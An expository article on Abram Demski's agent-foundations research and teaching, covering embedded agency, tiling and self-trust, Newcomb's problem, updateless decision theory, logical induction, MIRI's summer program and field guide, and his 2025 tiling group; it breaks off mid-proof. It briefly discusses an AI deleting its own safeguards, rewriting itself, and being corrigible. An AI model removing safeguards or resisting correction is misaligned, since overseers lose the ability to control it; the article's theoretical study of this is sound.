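# Abram Demski as mentor and teacher of agent foundations

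## Who Abram Demski is and what he teaches

Abram Demski is an AI safety researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, especially the question of when one agent can justifiably trust another. His best-known work is *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems that he wrote with Scott Garrabrant while both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. His interest in how a limited mind should reason about mathematics goes back further. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues credit a 2012 paper of his with what is, to their knowledge, the first formal statement of the requirement that a good mathematical reasoner never rule out a consistent theory in advance. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones, lists him on its mentor page, *Abram Demski*,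 as a research scientist at AFFINE, an organisation that runs seminars on the theory of aligning superintelligent AI. He has also taught at a MIRI summer retreat, in a group he recruited in 2024, and in 2026 as a mentor at MATS and AFFINE.

Demski works in agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are and how they should reason and choose, pursued to make AI safe. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, a program or an idealised reasoner. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the usual case for studying the idealised kind. Tests cannot cover every situation that a very capable system will meet, so its designers need to understand why its way of deciding should work in situations nobody foresaw. Someone who cannot say formally what the best decision would be, even in theory, is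 probably not ready to build something that approximates it. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that people may need working systems before anyone has finished the theory.

### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant begin with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He watches the screen, presses buttons, and holds the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. Nothing in the game can affect his brain, so he never has to think about himself. Most formal theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei. The clearest example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable world it might inhabit and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because the agent is computationally more powerful than any of the worlds it considers.

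Embedded agency is the study of agents like Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can come to work against the whole. Her world may contain copies of her, or people who can predict her. Even what it means for her to choose is unclear. Which action she takes is a fact about the world, and only one action will happen, so it is unclear what she is comparing it with.

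The five-and-ten problem is a toy example of how badly this can go. A program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and its payoff is whatever it takes. It has access to its own source code, and it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5 I get $5, and if I take the 10 I get nothing". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true whatever comes after it. So a proof of P would make P true, and this is provable in the program's own logic. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, says that whenever a system can prove that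 a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. The proof therefore exists, and with enough time to search, the program finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant are bothered that people can easily choose to take a $10 note, but nobody can yet write down what people are doing when they make that choice. They do not fear that real machines will leave the money behind.

### Tiling and self-trust

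Since Emmy can alter herself, she has to decide whether to. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them will preserve them when choosing whether to modify itself or build a successor. The properties repeat over time as tiles repeat across a plane. *Understanding Trust* (2025), which Demski wrote with two of his mentees, Hsia and Rapoport, makes the idea exact by dividing an agent's life into moments, each a single decision. One moment trusts another if it does not prefer to make any of a stated set of modifications to the other. Properties tile when earlier moments trust later ones.

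This matters for safety because if an AI system would delete a safeguard given the chance, its makers have to deny it that chance for as long as it runs. In *Seeking Collaborators*, his November 2024 call for people to work on tiling, Demski treats self-trust as central to this problem. An agent rewrites itself when it expects a rewritten version to do better, so an agent that trusts its later self's decisions has no reason to interfere with them.

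Such trust would be easy if the agent could foresee everything its later self will do. It usually can't, but it doesn't need to. A traveller plans the drive to a new city and works out the small steps on the way. Researchers use the term Vingean reflection for trusting a later or cleverer self without predicting its actions in detail. Demski and Garrabrant describe a narrow path between two failures. If an agent trusts its later self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves, it runs into Löb's theorem again and ends up inconsistent. If it trusts its later self for no reason, it can put a task off for ever, always confident of doing it later. Demski and colleagues avoid the problem with Löb's theorem by having the agent reason with probabilities instead of proofs, an approach that Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013.

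### Newcomb's problem

Most existing theories of choice fail the tiling test, and a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 shows how. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and she has since left.

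Someone who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) picks the act that would be the best news, and so takes one box, since agents who do that nearly always find the million. Someone who follows causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best effects, and nothing the agent does now can change whether the money is in the closed box. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, then taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so the CDT agent takes both whatever p is.

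We can ask how valuable it is, before the prediction, to be an agent that will do one thing or the other.

| Disposition | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own code at this point, before the prediction. The rewrite would influence the prediction. A CDT agent judges actions only by their effects, and these now favour the one-box disposition by $979,000, so the agent rewrites itself to take one box. By its own standard it should stop being a causal decision theorist, which means CDT does not tile.

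Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent that rewrites itself will do well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after the rewrite and badly in every one that began before. If it rewrites itself on Monday, it will take one box against a predictor who examines it on Tuesday. It will still take both boxes against a predictor who copied its code on Sunday, because nothing it does on Monday can affect what that predictor saw. So giving a CDT system access to its own code is not enough for it to fully repair itself.

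Decision theorists disagree about whether any of this counts against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a correct theory of choice to endorse its own use. They also report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time and call it rational. Joyce defends taking both boxes by arguing that the predictor rewards irrationality. If he is right, an agent that wants to become irrational for $979,000 has made no mistake. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) defend CDT differently. They suggest that the predictor may work by simulating the agent, and that the agent cannot tell whether it is the real chooser or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in, so CDT can recommend taking one box. They prove that under certain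 conditions the policies a CDT agent may then follow include the one that looked best in advance. This does not guarantee that the agent will follow that policy, and the agent has to hold some unusual beliefs about where it is.

### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the motive for the rewrite. It is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything, where a policy is a rule that specifies what to do for each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent uses the comparison in the table, $990,000 against $11,000, both before and after the prediction, so it takes one box without having had to bind itself.

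EDT gives the same answer as UDT here, and the two differ only once the agent learns something. In a variant of the problem, the closed box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if she predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, so the predictor almost always leaves them an empty box. A UDT agent leaves the $1,000, because leaving it was the better policy before anyone had looked. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend a close relative of UDT called functional decision theory, concede that this conclusion is odd and that most people think it rational to take both. They reply that agents inclined to take both rarely see a full box.

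As Soares and Fallenstein explain UDT, the agent chooses a policy and also treats its choice as the output of a procedure. If the predictor runs a copy of that procedure, the copy's output varies along with the agent's, which deals with the predictor who copied the code on Sunday. But the agent then has to suppose that a fixed procedure gives a different output from the one it does give. Soares and Fallenstein had no satisfactory account of how to do this, and the same problem made the program with the $5 note fail.

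Dai's theory comes in two versions, and Demski's later results depend on the difference. UDT 1.0 picks the best response to each observation as it comes, while UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first round wiped in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects to press red in the other round will press red in this one too. A UDT 1.1 agent compares $10 with $5 and presses green twice. But UDT 1.1 requires the agent to settle its response to everything in one enormous calculation, which no real agent could do.

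### Logical induction

Even UDT 1.0 relies heavily on the judgement of the agent's earlier self. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a real agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along, so its earlier self did not know enough to make all the decisions. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it describes reasoners who already know every consequence of their beliefs. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give it a probability of about 10%, and would change that figure after doing the calculation, without having observed anything new about the world.

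Logical induction is a formal model of a reasoner with limited computing power that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a stock market. Each claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the claim, so a price of 50 cents means 50%. A slow deductive process proves more theorems each day while traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a strategy that a computer can carry out in reasonable time (formally, polynomial time). The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

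For example, suppose the market priced every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader could sell one share in each, collecting 50 cents every time and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The average gain would be 40 cents a share, without end. The criterion rules out prices that allow such a profit. So if no quick method predicts the late digits, the prices of claims about them settle near 10 cents well before anyone has computed the digits.

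For tiling, the most useful consequence is that logical inductors learn to trust their future beliefs more than their current ones without falling into the paradoxes of self-reference. That is close to what Vingean reflection requires, for beliefs at least. But Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm wastes computing power, that its guarantees hold only in the long run, and that it does not make decisions. It is also awkward to combine with UDT, because a UDT agent would defer to the logical inductor's early prices, which can be almost anything since the traders have not had time to correct them. Demski has spent much of his research on getting the two to fit.

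### From trusting oneself to trusting an AI

Demski's definition of trust doesn't require the two parties to be one agent at different times. If the earlier party is a human and the later one is an AI system, the question is whether people who had built an AI to a given design would have reason to wish they had built it differently. Demski and colleagues treat this as a version of the AI alignment problem. If the roles are reversed, the question is about corrigibility, meaning whether an AI system would be content to leave people free to change it or switch it off.

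Going from self-trust to trust between humans and AI is a large step. In the simplest case, an agent and its later self share their goals and their way of making decisions, but a human and an AI system may share neither, and the human cannot fully write down her goals. Demski admitted in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers might completely solve tiling for logical inductors and still learn little about humans and AI, because the work deals mainly with systems whose values can be stated exactly. A second MATS mentor page accordingly presents self-trust as a simpler starting point that is already difficult. More recently, he has prioritized a model with two logical inductors over perfecting decision theory. One inductor represents human science and philosophy, the other represents progress in AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

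## Teaching at MIRI: the Summer Fellows Program and the research field guide

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a yearly retreat for people entering AI alignment research. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for clearer thinking. The first, in July 2015, lasted three weeks and was organised at short notice. The fifth ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. In their announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019), CFAR and MIRI invited mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in technical work on alignment. Food and lodging were free, but participants had to stay on site and could not have a big deadline just afterwards.

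The program had three parts. Participants got an overview of CFAR's material on applied rationality, which covers how human thinking goes wrong and how people can allow for their own biases. They also got a broad grounding in MIRI's view of AI safety, and then spent several days researching open questions with MIRI staff. The organisers wanted people to leave better at noticing where an argument's steps don't connect, and somewhat able to find a good question, pursue it and explain their progress to others. MIRI looked for much the same in its own staff. In a public Q&A (MIRI, 2016), MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor described the ideal colleague as someone who can take a thorny philosophical problem and isolate a part of it to state mathematically.

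MIRI and CFAR also ran a five-day program for computer scientists about every two months. MIRI's contact for applicants, who posted as colm, said that MSFP had more mathematics than this program and was more for people interested in the sub-problems of embedded agency. Garrabrant had sorted MIRI's research into four such sub-problems in 2017, as MIRI explains in *2017 in review* (2018). Decision theory is about how an agent inside the world should choose. Work on embedded world-models is about how it can represent a world that contains it. Robust delegation, which includes tiling, is about handing a task to a successor or another agent and being right to trust it. Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from pursuing goals of their own. *Embedded Agency* is Demski and Garrabrant's introduction to all four, so by 2019 MIRI was recruiting people for problems that Demski had helped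 to explain.

MIRI reports in *2016 in review* (2017) that the Open Philanthropy Project, one of its main funders, had published generally quite critical reviews of MIRI's work and had reservations about the agent foundations agenda.

### What Demski did at the program

Demski had already taken part in MSFP when MIRI (2016) announced in August 2016 that he had accepted a post as a research fellow, after a year of contributions as a research associate. MIRI did not say whether he attended the program to learn or to teach, or which summer he went, though it must have been one of the program's first two. He planned to start the job after finishing his PhD in computer science at the University of Southern California, and MIRI counts him among the researchers it hired in 2017.

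The best evidence that Demski was there in later years comes from the program's writing days. On 10 July 2018 and 22 August 2019, everyone at MSFP had the whole day to write posts for the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss work in progress. Ben Pace, who gathered the posts, explained in his *Announcement* (2019) of the second day that participants were practising using a forum to do research. The forum's parent site, LessWrong, normally got five or six posts a day, but the 2018 group wrote 28, and the 2019 group wrote 34 in under 24 hours, according to Pace's *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup 1* (2019).

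Demski wrote one post on each writing day. *Complete Class: Consequentialist Foundations* is in Pace's collection *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2019), and *Troll Bridge* is in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (2019). Each has drawn more comments than any other post from its day. Garrabrant, who was on MIRI's staff, also wrote posts on both days, so we cannot infer anyone's role from the collections. CFAR and MIRI did not name the teachers in their announcement, and it is unclear which classes or research sessions Demski led, if any.

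One of the 2019 posts, Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem*, does credit Demski. It discusses agents that choose their actions by the consequences, and that can gain by committing before anyone else does. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so each wants to do it first, and if both do it they crash. Kokotajlo worries that the rush leads agents to commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. The announcement of a later online *Meetup* on the subject includes his warning that people may be in this position themselves if they build a general AI and let it modify itself.

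Updateless decision theory makes the problem worse. An agent that becomes updateless in effect makes a great many commitments at once, and it has strong reasons to do so early. But a real agent has to decide how long to think about game theory, and about what other programs will do, before it binds itself. Kokotajlo adds that the pressure grows when agents bargain by predicting one another's reasoning, because the others are then reacting to the agent's thoughts. He says little more about this case because, he writes, Garrabrant, Wei Dai and Demski had already described it. He acknowledges a debt to their earlier work, but he does not mention anything Demski taught him at the retreat.

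Other participants wrote on Demski's subjects without any sign of such a debt. John Wentworth proved that for every logical inductor, some market of traders produces exactly the same prices. Donald Hobson started on a method for logical counterfactuals, the kind of "what if" about a fixed procedure that the program with the $5 note could not handle. He pictured logic as an enormous maze in which a path joins any two provably equivalent statements, so proving a theorem means finding a path. He hoped to base counterfactuals on something like the length of the proof, but had not finished the method when readers asked about the maze's purpose. Pace's summaries of the two posts do not mention Demski. The posts' subjects are weak evidence of his influence, since Garrabrant was also there and worked on the same things.

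MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) calls that summer's program "very successful" and singles out the writing day. MIRI also hired staff from the program. One was Nick Tarleton (MIRI, 2017), who had studied the consequences of proposed AI goal systems at the first program, but that was before Demski joined.

### MIRIx and the field guide

Through a program called MIRIx, MIRI also helped cover the basic expenses of outside groups that wanted to work on open problems in AI safety, and in 2016 it supported dozens of their events. In March 2019, *A new field guide for MIRIx* (2019) listed groups in Seattle and Vancouver and one that Daniel Herrmann, a writer from the 2018 writing day, was starting at the University of California, Irvine. The same post introduced MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019), a manual for people running such groups. Demski posted the guide on the AI Alignment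 Forum, and the forum's *Community* page shows it under his name, but the MIRI research team signed it. Nobody has said which parts are his, so its advice is best read as the team's.

The team explains why it wanted outside groups by comparing the alignment problem to an iron cube one metre on a side. The cube weighs about 16,000 pounds and a person can lift about 100, so some 150 friends ought to be able to move it, but only about ten fit around it. MIRI did not want its own staff to be the only people working on the problem. The team also gives readers a small exercise in decision theory. Dozens or hundreds of similar people will read the same page and reason in much the same way, so each should ask which policy would do the most good if all of them followed it. This applies something close to updateless reasoning to the decision whether to start a research group.

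### Choosing a question

The team's main advice to beginners is to stop thinking of research as study first and contribution later. There is always more to read, and nobody can tell in advance how much of it they will need, so people who wait until they feel qualified may wait for ever. They also get into the habit of absorbing information for its own sake. The team suggests a different procedure:

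1. Write down what you don't know how to do or feel confused about. Anyone with nothing to write should say "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem" and describe the solution until they get stuck.
2. Pick the question that seems most interesting.
3. Write down everything that might bear on it, without worrying at first about whether it is true, and then turn it into claims definite enough to be true or false.
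4. Keep going with the simplest case that is still confusing, and write up any mathematical result or question that comes out of it.

The team advises newcomers to follow their interests because this gives quick feedback. People can tell within minutes whether they understand something better, but it takes far longer to find out whether they have added to the world's knowledge. The team also wants newcomers to explore different directions, and fears a field in which a hundred bright people ask the same questions and make the same assumptions.

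Readers disputed this part most. In *Under what circumstances is "don't look at existing research" good advice?* (2019), Kaj Sotala pointed out that nobody gives this advice in physics, where people who invent theories without studying the subject become cranks. Sotala added that most fields have some natural assumption that is wrong for reasons an amateur is unlikely to discover alone. But Sotala thought the advice could also be good in old fields such as philosophy, where thinking for oneself still seems to help.

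One respondent rejected the advice almost entirely, including for alignment. This critic agreed that people should not put off thinking until they have learned linear algebra, probability, machine learning and all other possible background, but said that they should have questions almost immediately and should then look for what others have written. Working things out from first principles builds intuition by showing which approaches fail and why, but the critic thought it was almost always too slow to be worthwhile.

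Vanessa Kosoy, who had worked on logical uncertainty as a MIRI research associate, proposed thinking about the problem alone first, then reading everything, then combining the two. She thought the first stage should be short if many talented people had already tried the problem, and should end when the researcher is stuck and sees no way to get unstuck soon. A respondent with a background in theoretical physics agreed, and added that people in AI safety sometimes skip the reading or give up on it when it gets hard, then take credit for discoveries that outsiders already know, which puts experts off.

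Others had found that thinking first made the reading easier. One had spent a month in college looking for a fast way to solve 3-SAT, a famous problem in logic. The search failed, but the student later found the standard proofs about such problems much easier to understand because they had already played with similar ideas.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The MIRI team tells people to read papers when a question requires it, while its critic wants them to read as soon as they have the question. Agent foundations has less settled theory than physics, so a beginner misses less by thinking before reading. But it does have some, and someone working on self-trust who had never heard of Löb's theorem could spend months on an approach that the theorem rules out.

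In a comment on the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, the organiser of an AI safety meetup in Paris described the advice working in practice. The group had met to discuss how AI systems can learn from human preferences through reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), but nobody could explain the basic parts of a reinforcement learning problem. So the organiser dropped the topic and asked a question that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI had asked in an interview for the summer program: what would you do if you were the last alignment researcher on Earth and were forbidden to recruit others? A teenager who had competed in programming olympiads took the marker and began writing out probabilities. The organiser called it the most interesting discussion of 2019, though the group presumably learned nothing more about reinforcement learning.

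### Running a meeting

The team advises a founder to begin with one or two other people, because a larger group struggles to agree on a direction or even a meeting time. Once those few enjoy working together, they can invite three to six more. The group should then elect a president, so that one person has the standing to set the agenda and choose between good options. In a typical meeting, everyone lists questions on a board, small groups discuss the ones they like for 45 minutes, and then everyone compares notes before a break. Fewer than half of the meetings should focus on existing material, and ideally fewer than a third.

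The team insists that coming to a meeting should not make someone a member, and that the people who decide should be free to refuse without giving reasons. Turning someone away is awkward, but losing the whole group is worse. The team recommends giving new members small tasks early on, such as a ten-minute talk, and larger ones later, because people become loyal to groups that ask something of them. It also advises organisers to judge snacks by what they would pay for everyone to think 15% better, rather than by the ten dollars the chips cost.

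One reviewer complained that nearly all of this would suit any serious intellectual group and that the focus on alignment hid its wider use. The team calls its ideas about groups half-baked and asks readers to treat them as true in spirit but false in detail.

### Transmitters and receivers

The team divides a conversation for explaining ideas into two roles. The transmitter tries to get something across, which may be a half-formed idea or just a confusion. The receiver tries to understand it. Others may be in the room, but in any five minutes two people should do most of the talking, because an explanation that four or five people can all follow is usually worse.

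The receiver has the harder job. They repeat the idea in different words, so that the transmitter can hear what got lost, and write it on the whiteboard as formally as possible. Because it is easy to mistake a new idea for a familiar one, the receiver should think of at least two things the transmitter might mean and ask a question that distinguishes them. The receiver should save criticism until there is a clear proposal, and then try hard to break it. Even an idea with a fatal flaw may have a good intuition behind it, and an early attack can stop the transmitter from finding that intuition.

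The transmitter may say things that are probably false and decline to answer a question that leads away from the interesting part. Everyone else should speak less than a tenth of the time and watch for moments when the two are talking past each other or agreeing without understanding. Anyone may take over one of the roles when needed.

A full-time alignment researcher who reviewed the guide thought this was its most useful idea for full-time researchers, and had worked that way for years without having a name for it. The reviewer mildly objected to the advice to follow one's curiosity, since there are ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment, but accepted that the advice suits beginners who censor themselves too much.

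The Paris organiser had seen Demski listen as receiver at the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, a separate event from MSFP, while someone called Vlad, as transmitter, talked about optimisers. This account is one person's memory of one conversation.

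## The call for collaborators on tiling and the group that followed, 2024–2025

In 2024 MIRI changed its strategy and closed its agent foundations team, which left Demski without a job. He announced this in August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, a little over a month after his work there ended. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on grant applications and a job search. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing roughly what he was doing, so he planned to continue working on agent foundations, with tiling as his main program. He had no grant yet and asked readers for monthly donations. One reader pointed out he would need hundreds of donors at his highest level to make up a salary, and several told him to ask for more.

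Demski also wanted to work more openly. Highly secretive research at MIRI had left him feeling somewhat burned out. The idea had always been that something would happen if the researchers produced something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought secrecy slowed research by cutting off feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He still accepted secrecy for some work, roughly the kind that could make AI more dangerous, but he hoped to hold more of his research calls in public.

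A reader asked whether tiling just meant high-fidelity copying. Demski answered that an AI might preserve the parts of itself that matter for safety and radically change everything else. He added that the hard part is trust, since copying is easy.

### The terms and the reasons

That autumn AI Safety Camp (AISC), a part-time online program in which research leads recruit small teams, accepted Demski as a lead. In *Seeking Collaborators* he invited people to apply by 17 November 2024. The project would run from 11 January to 27 April 2025 and take ten hours a week, and he would lead it unpaid. People could apply to any number of AISC projects but join only one.

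Demski called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, but he knew of no one else who had worked on it and still did. He thought this was partly because people expected powerful AI soon, and tiling theorems were a long way from giving advice that was both practical and non-obvious. Many of the existing ideas were unpublished, so he wanted to teach them to a few people.

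In August he had said the research was meant to find out when AI systems will preserve their own safety properties and when people can justifiably trust AI systems. By November he had added corrigibility and the study of rationality itself as reasons for it. He hoped a decision theory that tiles would draw attention to considerations about AI risk that people would otherwise miss.

### The research plan

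Demski's plan began with the problems he considered most tractable and ended with some on which he called his ideas murky. Before researchers could study tiling in probabilistic agents, they needed a way for such an agent to represent itself. Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found one with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. But an agent with such an oracle can foresee everything its later self will do, which sidesteps the problem of Vingean reflection, and nobody could build the oracle.

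He therefore wanted the group to start with agents that can't finish every calculation, which meant building on logical induction. Sam Eisenstat had already proved a limited tiling result for such agents, and Demski thought this area had the clearest open problems. He also planned to use research on UDT that he had done with Martín Soto "last summer", none of which they had published by November 2024. This was probably the summer of 2023, because Demski and colleagues cite the work as a contribution to a symposium that year, titled "Logically updateless decision-making". Demski and Soto had found extra conditions on a logical inductor that allow a version of UDT, but not a very good one, and the work produced no tiling theorem. Soto concluded from the collaboration that, as far as anyone knew, a really satisfactory way to build an updateless agent probably did not exist.

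Demski next wanted to account for humans who are unsure of their own values. In an assistance game, a common model of an AI that learns what people want, the human knows their own values and the AI doesn't. He planned to use open-minded updatelessness, which, as LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains, lets an agent make some changes to the probabilities behind its choices without fully updating on what it sees. Ordinary UDT ties the agent to starting beliefs that somebody has to specify, and the open-minded version is meant for cases where nobody can yet specify them. Demski hoped to extend it to values, and suspected that this would clearly solve corrigibility.

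The next topic was AI systems that serve several people who disagree. Andrew Critch had shown how such a system could reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. This is a weak guarantee, since giving one person everything can satisfy it. Demski wanted outcomes that would not be catastrophic for anyone involved, and methods that are hard to manipulate by misreporting one's wishes. One idea was to let the traders in a logical inductor have values as well as beliefs. Critch had also assumed that everyone describes the world with the same concepts, and Demski wondered whether a market that admits new stocks could represent people acquiring new concepts.

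The last item was cooperation among several powerful AI systems with different values. Game theory gives grounds for pessimism about this, because in many situations where cooperation could be stable, almost any other outcome could be too, including some in which nobody gets what they want.

### The Löbian obstacle

The first tiling research studied agents that act only on what they can prove. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that if such an agent has the same axioms as its successors, trusting a successor would mean proving that everything it concludes is true.

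The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only after proving an action safe. The agent doesn't know which proofs its successor will find, so it must prove that any action the successor can prove safe is safe. Since the two share axioms, this means proving that its own proofs of safety can be trusted. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if I can prove this action safe, it is safe" can already prove the action safe. An agent that could prove this statement for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

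In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, one reader asked how much the obstacle mattered. The reader preferred to study AI systems in which one layer of the learning algorithm stays fixed, however powerful the rest becomes, because it might be easier to show that they will behave well.

Demski replied that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him and needed less suspicious-looking solutions, and he thought maximising expected value better described what agents do. He preferred to prove safety properties of the system as a whole rather than the safety of every single action. The proofs would rest on assumptions as reasonable as possible, and the next step would be to check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. He still thought reasoning like Löb's could matter for cooperation between agents, though there he hoped to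 replace Löb's theorem with a related result, Payor's Lemma.

The two also had different ideas of how the theory would be used. The reader imagined a single AI system just capable enough to perform one decisive act that would make the world safer. Demski did not rule this out, but he was more optimistic about safety criteria that many researchers could agree on and that might be applied to commercial AI through regulation.

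Someone also challenged the idea of a fixed layer, arguing that if people don't understand the algorithm a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains smaller agents with their own views on self-improvement. The reader answered that good enough guarantees about the system would also cover its parts, but doubted that people could work out how to train such a system within two decades.

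Another reader proposed starting with a toy example, in which researchers would take a program that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and alter its code slightly so that it plays worse but keeps the same goal. If the altered program is general enough and can edit itself, it should try to turn itself back into the original. They could study how it might do so correctly, and then widen the gap between the two programs.

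### The group

Demski took on four mentees: Hanna Gabor, Roman Malov, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport. AI Safety Camp reports in its summary of the project that he gave a weekly talk on his research agenda and met with each mentee individually every week, apart from occasional cancellations. That made five sessions in a full week, a lot of attention for a volunteer to give to people who had signed up for ten hours.

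He opened the lectures to the public, in keeping with his plan to work more openly. The invitation link he posted for the first lecture covered only that event. In *Lecture Series on Tiling Agents #2* (2025), he posted a new link for the second week and a recording of the first session, and asked whether anyone knew how to invite people to a whole series. A few outsiders came to the weekly meetings.

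In April he invited anyone interested to a presentation on the 24th, where the group would summarize its thinking since January. He suggested it as a good way for newcomers to find out whether the group suited them, since most members planned to keep meeting on Thursdays after the camp ended. Hsia and Malov were still meeting him regularly when AISC wrote its summary, and in January 2026 the weekly meetings were still running and open to newcomers.

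The recordings took longer. Demski had hoped public videos explaining his agenda would be one of the project's main products, but he dislikes listening to himself talk and found it hard even to review other people's edits. By January 2026 he had posted two videos, minimally edited by AI, and promised more soon.

### *Understanding Trust*

Demski had drafted *Understanding Trust* in 2024 for ILIAD, an AI alignment conference with about 120 attendees, and all four mentees helped revise it during the camp. Hsia and Rapoport became coauthors, and the final version, dated 11 March 2025, thanks Gabor and Malov for their feedback. The paper appeared with eight others in the conference's first proceedings. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), the organisers were satisfied with the overall quality but admitted that people often judged work outside their expertise, because each author was randomly assigned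 two other submissions to review. The process also took more than eight months.

In the paper, an agent's memories count as part of what it observes. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in a certain way to some other observation. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also perfectly fake doing so.

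Demski and colleagues then assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does, not on how it thinks. A fair world may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent could walk another way, but not for the programming language it runs on. Without an assumption like this, no tiling theorem could hold, because the world could punish agents for staying as they are.

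For UDT 1.1, which picks a whole policy at once, fairness is enough. For any policy that includes soldering, there is another that leads to exactly the same behaviour, in which the robot pretends to solder and later does what the soldering would have forced it to do. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a decision it has yet to make.

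UDT 1.0 makes its decisions one at a time, so it can get stuck pressing red when pressing green twice would give a better result. An agent stuck this way has a good reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. UDT 1.0 then has no strict preference for self-modification either. But the agent trusts itself here only because the theorem assumes its decisions are good, an assumption that Demski and colleagues call bold and unjustifiable.

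The third theorem is the main result, and in it the agent has to reason about how it will decide. Suppose a robot could solder its circuits on Monday so that it is bound to recharge on Tuesday. The proof compares this with the best it can do on Monday without soldering:

1. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder on Monday and recharging on Tuesday anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption. It comes with a restriction that each self-modification fixes a single response to a different observation and can't force further self-modifications.
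2. Pretending and then recharging is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions for the two days, as long as the Monday action leaves the robot's circuits alone.
3. The robot expects to do at least as well as that if it takes the best Monday action and its Tuesday self picks the Tuesday half of the best pair, whatever that half is. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value).
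4. The robot is certain that the Tuesday half of the best pair is also the action that looks best on Tuesday when considered alone. This assumption rules out the trap with the red and green buttons.
5. The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on Tuesday, and so will take the action that looks best then. Supposing that it does so adds nothing to what it already believes, so the value it has reached is just the value of its best Monday action without soldering.

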